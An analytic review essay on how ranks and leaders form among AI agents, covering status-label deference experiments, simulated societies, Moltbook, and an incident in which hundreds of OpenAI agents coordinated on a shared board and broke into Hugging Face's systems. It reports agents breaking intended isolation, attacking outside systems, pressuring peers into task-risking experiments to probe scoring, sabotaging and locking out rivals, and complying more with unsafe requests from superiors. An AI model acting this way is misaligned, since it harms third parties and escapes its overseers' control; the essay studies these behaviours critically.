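When group members are replaced over time, a hierarchy also needs a supply of new differences between them. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated agents that gathered food in groups of three, with one acting as speaker. The rule for choosing the speaker exaggerated small differences in ability. At a sensitivity of 1, for example, an agent with ability 101 would speak 58% of the time alongside two agents with ability 100, compared with 34% if speakers were chosen in proportion to ability. Children mostly inherited the ability of their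 stronger parent, with some random mutation.

Stable hierarchies formed reliably only when mutations were large enough, while differences in the starting population mattered mainly early on. This follows partly from the set-up, because Mao and Tino measured hierarchy by who listened to whom, and when agents have nearly the same ability, there is little difference for the rule to exaggerate. Each agent's ability was also fixed for life, so the model has no winner or loser effects.

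### Do such hierarchies help the group?

Barkett treats hierarchy among AI systems as a danger, but Rachum and colleagues hope to use it. They argue that dominance hierarchies help animals and people cooperate, because a subordinate that yields prevents a fight that would hurt both sides. They also argue that AI agents could benefit in the same way.

The payoffs in Chicken Coop partly support this. Two agents earn a combined 3 points when one attacks and the other yields, nothing when both yield, and lose 20 when both attack. If each attacked 38% of the time, the rate at which both are indifferent between attacking and yielding, they would lose a combined 1.5 points or so per round. A settled hierarchy is therefore much better for the group than constant conflict.

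But taking turns would earn the same 3 points and share them equally. The agents couldn't do this because they saw only who their opponent was, not what had happened in the previous round. The experiment therefore can't show that a hierarchy is better than a fairer arrangement. The agent at the bottom loses 2 points every round, and fighting back wouldn't help, because its opponents would keep attacking and it would lose 10 in each crash.

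A stable hierarchy does not necessarily rank agents by ability. In Leimar and Bshary's model, where stronger animals suffered less from fighting, the average correlation between rank and fighting ability ranged from 0.75 to 0.89, depending on the conditions. In Chicken Coop, agents had no underlying ability that rank could reflect. If two coding agents kept overwriting each other's work, a dominance relationship would end the conflict, but the agents might then always keep the worse patch.

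Rachum and colleagues also suggest giving real tasks to dominance-seeking agents built on large pretrained models. They hypothesise that such agents would be easier to understand and correct, because human operators might recognise their own way of making decisions in them. Barkett has nearly the opposite worry, that agents would resist correction to protect their standing. Chicken Coop can't resolve this disagreement because it had no operator trying to correct the agents.

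The agents in Rachum and colleagues' study also did not seek rank in the sense that worries Barkett. They learned how to respond to each opponent, and their ranks were a by-product. Rachum and colleagues leave dominance-seeking to future work, for which they suggest algorithms that account for how other agents learn. Such an agent might attack at a loss now to teach its opponent to yield later.

### Language-model agents

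This kind of hierarchy is less likely among language-model agents than among the agents in Chicken Coop, for two reasons. Language-model agents' weights usually stay fixed while they work, so losing a conflict changes their later behaviour only if a record of it remains in their memory or instructions. They are also often copies of the same model, so they may lack the small differences that feedback could amplify.

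Copies of a language model have trouble splitting into an attacker and a yielder. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 play Chicken and asked them to reach one of the two stable outcomes. They struggled even when they could talk to each other first, though their messages were coherent. With further training, they fully converged on a stable outcome only when the researchers also added a trained mechanism to the game to guide them.

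*Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this problem the "symmetry trap". In its tests, agents had to choose different targets without getting in each other's way. Agents with identical prompts never completed an episode when the randomness in their choices was turned off. Publicly naming one Leader and the other Follower made no difference. Turning up the randomness separated them on some steps, but they still collided on others.

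Stronger models may be better at coordinating without communication. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), thirteen models were told that they were playing against copies of themselves, and they could not communicate. In two-player games, two of the most advanced models consistently did better than the standard prediction for players who can't coordinate. Performance dropped substantially in team games with four or more interchangeable agents.

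Teams of different models wouldn't have the symmetry problem. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates don't tell us which model would yield in a conflict, because the prisoner's dilemma is a different game from Chicken. But if models also differ in how readily they yield, a mixed team could have a dominance order from its first conflict, before its members had learned anything about each other.

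## How language models respond to status labels

Developers often rank a team of language-model agents before it does any work by giving the agents titles. Barkett used a version of the 1972 experiment on Air Force sergeants to test whether titles alone change which agents yield.

### Barkett's experiment

Each trial used two separate runs of a language model that shared no memory, and had four steps:

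1. Both models read the same film review and rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each model received a message introducing its partner.
3. Each model saw both ratings.
4. Each model gave a final rating, with much the same encouragement to take advice that the sergeants had received.

Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating by more than 0.01 in the direction of its partner's first rating.

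In some pairs, one model was labelled a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". In others, the two were given equal standing or no information about status. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. The rest paired GPT-4.1 nano with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Barkett ran about 500 trials in each of six conditions, although the methods chapter gives the number as 50.

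| Pair | First model deferred | Second model deferred | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (senior) and GPT-4.1 nano (junior) | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 nano, equal standing | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (senior) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (junior) | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (junior) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (senior) | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal standing | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
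| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, no status given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

The labels clearly affected GPT-4.1 nano. When two copies of it were paired, the one labeled junior deferred more than twice as often as the one labeled senior. When paired with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano deferred about half as often when labeled senior as it did otherwise.

Barkett worries that a senior label makes a model overconfident. A coding agent with the title "lead engineer" could keep a faulty patch after another agent has pointed out the fault. But Barkett did not report whether the final ratings were more or less accurate, even though every review in the dataset was marked positive or negative. So we can't tell whether the senior models were rejecting good advice or bad advice.

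### Does capability outweigh status?

Barkett also concludes that differences in capability "dominate" status. The evidence is that GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in about three quarters of trials whatever its label, much more often than GPT-4.1 nano did when paired with a copy of itself. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable, and that a label can't override it.

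The models probably had no way to know their partners' actual ability. The prompts in the thesis's appendix introduced the partner by gender, education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise, but never named the model. In the condition without status, the introduction said only that there was a partner. The only evidence a model received of its partner's actual ability was the partner's numerical rating of one review.

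The behaviour of GPT-4.1 nano, the stronger model, also doesn't fit the explanation that models defer more when they recognise a better judge. When both models had equal status, it deferred in 42.5% of trials with a copy of itself and in 75.7% of trials with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the explanation to hold, GPT-4.1 nano must have mistaken the weaker model for the better judge.

A more mundane explanation is that identical models often agree. Under Barkett's definition, a model can defer only if its first rating differs from its partner's. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano reading the same review will sometimes both answer 0.85, so neither can defer in that trial. Suppose GPT-4.1 nano moves towards its partner in 80% of disagreements, whoever the partner is. If it disagrees with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 95% of trials and with its copy in 53%, it will defer in 76% and 42% of trials respectively, almost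 exactly as observed. Barkett doesn't report how often the first ratings matched, so this is only a possibility, but it would explain the whole supposed effect of capability on GPT-4.1 nano.

Matching ratings also complicate one of the status results. Barkett measured the "pure status effect" by comparing the junior copy's 59.2% with the 44.1% of a copy with equal standing. But the models received their titles before they rated anything, so the titles may lead a senior expert and a junior trainee to rate the same review differently, which would give the junior more chances to defer. The gap between senior and junior copies avoids this problem, because both members of a pair face the same disagreements.

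The results fit a simpler account in which being called senior makes GPT-4.1 nano defer less, while labels have no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials under every label. This would explain why the hierarchy disappeared when Barkett reversed the labels and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior title. Running two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo as senior and junior would have tested this account, but none of the six conditions did so.

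The high rates in mixed pairs may reflect averaging rather than deference in the usual sense. Each sergeant in the 1972 experiment had to choose between two answers, whereas Barkett's models could settle on a value between theirs. If one model rates a review 0.6 and the other 0.8, and both settle on 0.7, both count as having deferred. Averaging is a sensible way to be accurate and requires no judgment about rank.

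### Instruction or social signal?

In a pilot, Barkett described the partners' credentials and expertise, much as studies of people do, and found a gap of only 6 points (p = .23). Barkett then rewrote the prompts for the main experiment, assigning hierarchical roles and stating whose judgement "takes precedence", and the gap rose to 35 points.

Barkett's own explanation is that the models were following instructions. A statement that a partner has a PhD and 18 years of experience is information, but a statement that the partner's judgement "should be given significant weight" is an instruction. A junior model that then moves its rating is like a clerk who enters the supervisor's figure because office rules require it, whether or not the clerk respects the supervisor.

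This explanation is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. With a p-value of .23, the pilot's 6-point gap was about 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about −4 to 16 points. The sergeants who knew only their partner's rank also showed a 6-point gap. The measures differ, but it would be odd to count the same gap as a status effect in people and as no effect in models.

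Barkett also concludes that models, unlike people, do not carry status over from one domain to an unrelated one, but the experiment did not test this. The sergeants' ranks had nothing to do with judging rectangles, whereas Barkett deliberately gave the models expertise in the task itself, rating sentiment. A model that gives weight to relevant expertise may simply be using evidence.

A better test is to add a title without telling the model how to treat it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) did this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. In one condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time without titles and 20.6% of the time when one peer's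 name carried a tag such as "team leader". The rate rose for all four models. With the tag, models that had started with a wrong answer corrected it slightly less often, 30.4% of the time instead of 32.7%.

Qu and colleagues also report that models followed the tagged peers much more often as the number of tags rose from one to five. This result is harder to interpret because the tagged peers all gave one answer and the others all gave the opposing one, so with five tags there was also a five-to-one majority. The models may have been following the majority rather than the titles.

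Titles can also affect the agent that holds them. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. Both agents were originally called "General Public". The researchers then kept the conversation the same and changed only the second agent's role name, for example to "Judge" or "Expert". They compared the first agent's opening verdict with the second agent's verdict one turn later:

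| Second agent's role | Agreement, GPT-4o | Agreement, DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General Public | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Judge | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Expert | 65.0% | 85.0% |

Agents with an authoritative title were less inclined to go along with the first speaker. When GPT-4o spoke first, it did not defer much more to a second agent with such a title. By the fourth turn, the first agent's agreement with the second agent's verdict had risen by 7.5 points when the second agent was another member of the public, 8.7 when it was a judge and 5.0 when it was an expert. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works mainly because the agents that have it hold their positions, which matches Barkett's finding for the senior label.

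However, Choi and colleagues did not control for the effect of a different name. Two agents with the same role and instructions are likely to make similar judgments, and giving one of them any new role might make them diverge. If calling the second agent "Gardener" had also cut agreement to 60%, the drop would have had little to do with authority.

Another finding is hard to explain as instruction-following. Developers usually put their instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over user messages. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models conflicting demands and found that they did not reliably put the system prompt first. As Zeng (2025) recounts in *Who is In Charge?*, the same research found that the models obeyed social cues much more strongly, such as when a CEO's demand conflicted with an intern's. In that test, according to *Steering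 Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), both demands appear in a single user message and only the wording shows who has authority.

To find the source of this difference inside Llama 3.1 8B, Zeng trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity which of two conflicting demands it would obey. The patterns that predicted its choice between a CEO and an intern resembled those for the choice between a scientific journal and a blog, and between a majority and a minority. They had little in common with the patterns for the choice between the system prompt and the user. This could mean that the model processes social rank separately from official priority. But each social conflict put both demands in one message, while the system and user demands came in separate messages, so the classifiers may have picked up the layout of the prompt.

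A demand from a CEO is still an instruction, so these tests measure whose orders a model obeys rather than whose opinion it believes. The clearest evidence that a title matters without an order comes from Qu and colleagues, whose tags changed behaviour by about 5 points. Most of Barkett's 35-point gap probably comes from an explicit statement about whose judgement counts.

### Persuasion and unsafe requests

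In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied rank in longer conversations. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. They also gave each agent a short description of the person it was playing. Human annotators judged that 96.5% of a sample of these pairs differed in rank. The researchers did not tell the lower-ranked agent to defer.

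In the persuasion test, which used 11 of the role pairs, one agent tried to change the other's mind. The researchers took the first two turns from an existing dataset of persuasive dialogues and let the agents continue. In the safety test, one agent made a request that the other should refuse. The researchers ran both tests with the higher-ranked agent as the speaker and then with the lower-ranked one. GPT-5 judged the outcomes.

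| Model | Persuaded by lower-ranked speaker | Persuaded by higher-ranked speaker | Complied with lower-ranked requester | Complied with higher-ranked requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
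| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every model complied slightly more often with higher-ranked speakers. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests from superiors and 5.2% of those from subordinates. This is a relative increase of about 40%, which could matter for a system that handles millions of requests. But GPT-5 refused more than 92% of unsafe requests from superiors, so whether a request was unsafe mattered far more than who made it.

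We should be cautious about gaps this small. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in only about 80% of the cases they checked. If its mistakes had nothing to do with rank, they would tend to hide a real difference. But GPT-5 was given the whole conversation, which could reveal who was the boss, and a bias about who should win may have influenced its verdicts.

It is also unclear which agent caused the gap. Language models played both sides, and a model playing a principal may argue more forcefully than one playing a teacher. The teacher might be responding to a better argument rather than to the principal's rank. Giving both speakers the same words throughout, as Choi and colleagues did, would settle the question.

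There is better evidence that models imitate how people of different ranks talk. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than others do. When the agents worked together on a task, first-person plural pronouns made up 3.71% of GPT-5's words as the superior and 3.15% as the subordinate. First-person singular pronouns made up 0.77% and 1.15%. GPT-4.1 showed a larger difference, while Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Med showed almost none. Nobody had told the models to change their pronouns, so instruction-following can't easily explain the difference. This supports the claim that models reproduce status patterns from human text, at least when they are playing human characters.

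The imitation was incomplete, however. Lower-ranked people tend to adapt their style to their superiors more than their superiors adapt to them, but Vijjini and colleagues found no significant difference between ranks in any model. They measured adaptation from how often speakers used eight kinds of word, such as articles and prepositions.

To find out where in training the effects arise, the researchers also compared models trained on example responses with models further trained on preferences between responses. The persuasion and compliance gaps hardly differed, so the researchers attribute the effects mainly to pretraining, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text, and to the conversation itself. But the models trained on example responses had already learned to follow instructions. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction training, the researchers would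 have needed to test a model that had only been pretrained.

### Model size

Vijjini and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive to rank. In a comparison of two sizes from each of three model families, the gap between higher- and lower-ranked speakers shrank every time:

| Family | Persuasion gap, smaller and larger model | Compliance gap, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
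| Mistral (7B, 24B) | 4.1 and 3.3 points | 3.3 and −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 6.1 and 1.6 points | 2.0 and 1.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 72B) | 4.7 and 1.8 points | 1.8 and 0.9 points |

This would be good news, since it suggests that the problem will fade as models improve. But the paper's figures for the gaps are inconsistent. Its main results give Llama 3.1 70B a compliance gap of 2.1 points, slightly more than the smaller Llama's, rather than 1.1. A breakdown by stage of the conversation puts the larger model's persuasion gap at 5.6 points after five turns and 5.2 after fifteen, rather than 1.6. The smaller model's gaps at those stages were 6.1 and 5.7. On these figures, making Llama almost nine times larger barely changed its response to rank.

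### Prompting as a remedy

A developer might try to remove the effect of rank by telling the agents to ignore it. Vijjini and colleagues added a definition of the effect to the prompt and told the model to aim for a "high", "low" or "no" degree of it. In the results below, the first figure in each pair is for a lower-ranked speaker and the second is for a higher-ranked one:

| Instruction | GPT-5 persuaded | GPT-5 complied | Llama 3.1 8B persuaded | Llama 3.1 8B complied |
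|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7%, 18.2% | 5.2%, 7.4% | 20.5%, 26.6% | 7.0%, 9.0% |
| High degree | 15.5%, 18.0% | 5.1%, 7.2% | 19.8%, 25.9% | 6.8%, 8.8% |
| Low degree | 5.4%, 6.9% | 1.2%, 1.5% | 17.3%, 22.4% | 5.9%, 7.2% |
| No degree | 1.6%, 1.8% | 0.2%, 0.3% | 15.8%, 20.7% | 5.3%, 6.8% |

With the corrective instruction, GPT-5 almost stopped complying with unsafe requests, whoever made them, and GPT-4.1 responded similarly. Llama improved only a little, as did the other open models, by about as much. A team that mixes models could therefore include some agents that follow the instruction and others that mostly don't.

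The gap in persuasiveness between senior and junior colleagues nearly vanished for GPT-5, but only because almost nobody could persuade it of anything. This makes the result less encouraging, because an unbiased agent would still be open to good arguments from colleagues of either rank. An agent that is about equally closed to both might dismiss a correct bug report.

Asking for a "high" degree of deference had practically no effect on either model. Deference should have increased if the models simply followed instructions about rank. The wording may have been too abstract, since Barkett's prompts were much more concrete about whose judgement the junior model should weigh. Safety training may also have stopped the models from complying with more unsafe requests, but that wouldn't explain why they were no easier to persuade.

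### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Barkett's experiment or that of Vijjini and colleagues on models released in 2026. The closest evidence is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which tested twelve models, including Kimi K2.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as purchasing assistants in a simulated company.

The assistant's instructions contained an environmental rule that large purchases must come from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while an uncertified one offered better quality and faster delivery for $2,800. When the rule was a plain command and nothing else interfered, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. Obedience fell sharply when a manager authorised an exception or asked the assistant to put saving money first.

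Newer models can evidently still ignore a rule when a superior wants them to. But pressure from ordinary employees also caused large failures, so high rank wasn't necessary. A manager's message also combines rank with a request and a reason to grant it, so Okamoto and colleagues would have to send the same message from both a manager and an intern to isolate the effect of rank.

Their manager was also human, as were the characters in the conversations that Vijjini and colleagues studied. Models may treat other AI agents differently. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared answers labelled as coming from friends, human experts or other language models, and found that the human expert label had more influence than the language model label. An agent might therefore defer more readily to a human director than to another agent with the same title.

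## Leaders and ranks that arise in groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can end up with leaders that nobody appointed. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents separate cybersecurity tasks and intended them to work alone, but they found a way to write to one another on a shared message board. About 700 of them later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

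*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

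### A founder and a successor

The board began when an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 asked the others for ideas, having concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work longer. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research".

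The successor then organised much of the board's work. It reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should find a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that these were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

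The successor had a lot of influence for one agent among hundreds, but it was far from being in control, since other agents sent the remaining 90% of assignments. The sample included only 30 agents, so the true share that received work from the successor's chain could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. A share of 30% also doesn't require a deep chain of command. If each assignment had a 10% chance of coming from the successor, an agent that received three or four would have a 27% to 34% chance of getting at least one from it, even if no agent passed work on. The figures also count work that agents received, and they may not have carried out all of it.

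Leadership changed with the project. An agent called JAN183411 became one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face after a technical breakthrough, and it and an agent called LILY assigned others to separate "lanes" of work. The successor was not a main coordinator. Expectation states theory would explain JAN183411's rise by the breakthrough's effect on the others' performance expectations, which it raised. But a breakthrough also gives an agent information that the others need for their next step, and they may have followed JAN183411 for that reason alone.

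About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model, so most were copies of one another, unlike the reinforcement-learning agents in Chicken Coop. But the board recorded what each agent had done, so one encounter could affect the next. The agents also had different tasks, budgets and arrival times, and ranks could form from these differences.

Leaders can be hard to spot even in a detailed record. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a collective project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the successor's.

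### Owners, holds and vetoes

Much of the order on the board came from rules about who could change what. A shared resource or project could have an "owner". Agents posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal.

In one case, an agent called B owned a file that its team depended on. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes itself. B seems to have treated ownership as a job that someone else could do, whereas an agent that cared about its position might have objected.

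Agents could also veto one another without being in charge. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing an outsider. Another vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent's standing may have helped, since it had made some of the board's most important discoveries. However, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote mentions only the veto and its grounds.

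The rules often failed. One agent proposed a high-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected that a colleague was reckless or malicious.

Authority on the board also rested on names that anyone could use. On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which let others check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents did so, but they signed only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature, treating it only as a status cue.

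### Pressure to take risks for the group

Some of the research required agents to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. The successor often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, and the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left.

One agent agreed to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A second agent told the first that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save "hundreds", and added "please honor commit". The first agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and appears to have gone ahead.

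An agent's budget affected its place in the group. The successor had a large budget and gave out work, while agents that were about to run out took many of the risks, because an agent that will soon stop anyway has less to lose. But other agents also persuaded one with a very large budget to give up its run. Agents could also back out. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before finishing because it decided that the danger to its own task was too great.

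The pressure shows how a group could harm some of its members without any member seeking rank. In the messages Wijk and colleagues quote, the recruiters appealed mainly to promises and the good of the group. Deference to the coordinator may also have played a part, because the reluctant agent noted that the coordinator expected the sacrifice.

### Did the leaders want to lead?

The successor may have become a leader because it wanted to lead, or because hundreds of agents had work to divide. When many agents work on the same problem, they often repeat one another's work. An agent that tracks who is doing what can save the others time, so they have a reason to report to it. It learns from their reports what still needs doing, which makes its next assignments more useful. An agent can become the centre of the group this way without caring about its position.

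Most of the evidence fits this division-of-labour explanation. The founder handed its leading role to an agent that could work for longer. The successor let others coordinate the attack and lost interest when it didn't seem to help with its own goals. Agents freely posted their discoveries, though they could have withheld them to make other agents dependent.

The agents' stated motives support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. By these labels, 97 agents cited wanting information about how OpenAI scored their tasks, 25 cited direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 cited helping peers or returning favours. None of the seven categories concerned standing in the group. But the 100 agents were mostly followers rather than leaders, and the investigators did not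 have time to check the labels.

A more calculating motive is harder to rule out. The successor believed it had spoiled its own chance of passing its task, and the research it directed might have repaired the damage, so it had something to gain from directing other agents. Its willingness to let others lead is also consistent with this motive.

Policy Tensor (2026) interprets the events more politically in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, calling the successor's plan to delegate a "power move", the successor a "self-appointed ring leader" and the result a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use "big man" for a leader who holds no office and wins followers through persuasion and generosity. The term partly fits an agent that had no title and led by giving out work, but big men typically compete for renown, and there is little sign of that here. "Self-appointed" also leaves out the founder's decision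 to hand over its research.

Policy Tensor's main puzzle is how a leader could arise among "virtually identical" agents. The successor's larger budget explains a good part of this, since the founder gave it as the reason for the handover. Policy Tensor also argues that nobody had trained the agents to accept a leader. However, a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they acted on one another's requests. If agents treat any posted assignment as an instruction, they will follow whichever agent posts assignments, whether or not they respect it. Barkett's experiment also had trouble distinguishing obedience from status. Researchers could separate the two by posting identical assignments under the successor's name and under an unknown one.

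The essay is more convincing when it attributes the agents' roles to work that some agents had already done. That work shaped what later agents found to do, so small early differences could grow into separate jobs. This is close to the division-of-labour explanation and doesn't require any agent to have sought power.

Any account of the board's leaders also depends on how the investigators read the transcripts. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts and may have overstated how well coordinated those agents were.

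### Teams with and without a chief

Controlled experiments also suggest that agents can divide work without anyone in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that could talk on a shared forum and received identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had given them roles.

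In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were free to form their own teams, while others had a list of team types to fill. In a third version, the prompt named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. With games that poor, any benefit from having a leader would have been hard to detect. Some of the newer models also avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, which leaves a leader less to coordinate.

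Giving agents incompatible goals produced something much closer to dominance. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model began to sabotage their rivals' work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An agent that locked out its rivals became dominant as a by-product of trying to finish its task.

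Anthropic notes that agents currently have "no reputation to lose" and no colleagues who remember them. The OpenAI agents' message board changed this for a few days because it kept their names and past work visible.

### Simulated societies

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for ranks in a simulated village over 30 rounds. Twelve of the 18 agents belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no kin. In each round, the agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their labour among three goods. Each agent then chose its own work. The program pooled the goods and shared them out according to the agents' preferences. The agents held no votes, and none could enforce a proposal. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' choices matched what it had proposed for them.

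Authority remained unequal throughout, and the agents that made the most proposals had the most authority. An agent's authority didn't reliably depend on how elaborately it spoke or how well off it was. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority comes from controlling the agenda, which would fit the successor on OpenAI's message board. But their measure partly guarantees this result, because an agent that makes no proposals to others has zero authority by definition. An agent also gets a high score for proposing what the others would have done anyway, which becomes easier once everyone has settled into a speciality.

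Nobody assigned leaders in this village, but the prompts drew the agents' attention to rank. After each round, agents rated one another's actions on five scales, including one for how much respect or status an action acknowledged and one for attempts to command or submit. Each agent also rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5. Another prompt instructed each agent to plan its next move as a "strategic social agent" with allies and adversaries in mind.

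When the researchers then removed the rating and trust modules, specialisation hardly changed, perhaps because agents got better at whatever work they did. Average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Language models seem to specialise readily, but their influence over one another seems to depend much more on prompts about social relations.

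The fall in authority is hard to interpret. Without the modules, agents directed more of their proposals at themselves, and with DeepSeek-V3 the share of proposals made to the other clan fell from 6.9% to 0.7%. Agents that make fewer proposals to others will tend to score lower even if those proposals are just as persuasive. A fall in average authority also doesn't show that the group became more equal, because everyone's authority could have fallen by the same proportion. Ji and colleagues also report identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, to three decimal places, on specialisation, coordination and authority. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

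Unequal influence can also appear before agents see any ranking. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents imitated some members more than others before the researchers introduced public scores or a ranking, and the difference lasted for several cycles. Later versions let agents follow one another and see how they ranked, which could easily have strengthened the pattern. The sessions lasted only about an hour, which the paper acknowledges is too short to tell whether the same agents would keep leading.

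Agents can have different roles without having different ranks. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) cite work by Takata and colleagues in which identical agents drifted into distinct roles. But Lee and colleagues argue that a real society also needs members with their own objectives, which they can pursue even against the group's interests. The planner, programmer and reviewer in a software team do different jobs but serve a single goal, so they have little to gain from competing for rank unless it brings one of them something the others don't get.

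### Moltbook

Moltbook offers evidence on a much larger scale. *Agents of Chaos* describes it as a Reddit-style social platform restricted to AI agents, with 2.6 million registered. Agents post, comment and vote, so researchers can measure how much attention each one gets.

Attention on Moltbook is extremely unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured inequality over 12 days from 28 January 2026 using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. A value of 0.992 would result if 0.8% of accounts shared all the upvotes equally and the rest had none. Accounts that joined early gained the most. The paper attributes this partly to public vote counts and trending feeds, which direct more attention to posts that already have it. It also suggests that agents may rarely challenge popular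 accounts because developers train language models to be agreeable.

Other measures are less extreme. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that a small share of content attracted much of the engagement, as on human platforms.

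A hierarchy requires a lasting order, and Moltbook may not have one. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) scored agents' influence separately for each day, giving an agent a higher score if influential agents paid attention to it. Influence was concentrated at first but spread out as the platform grew, and the most influential agents changed from day to day.

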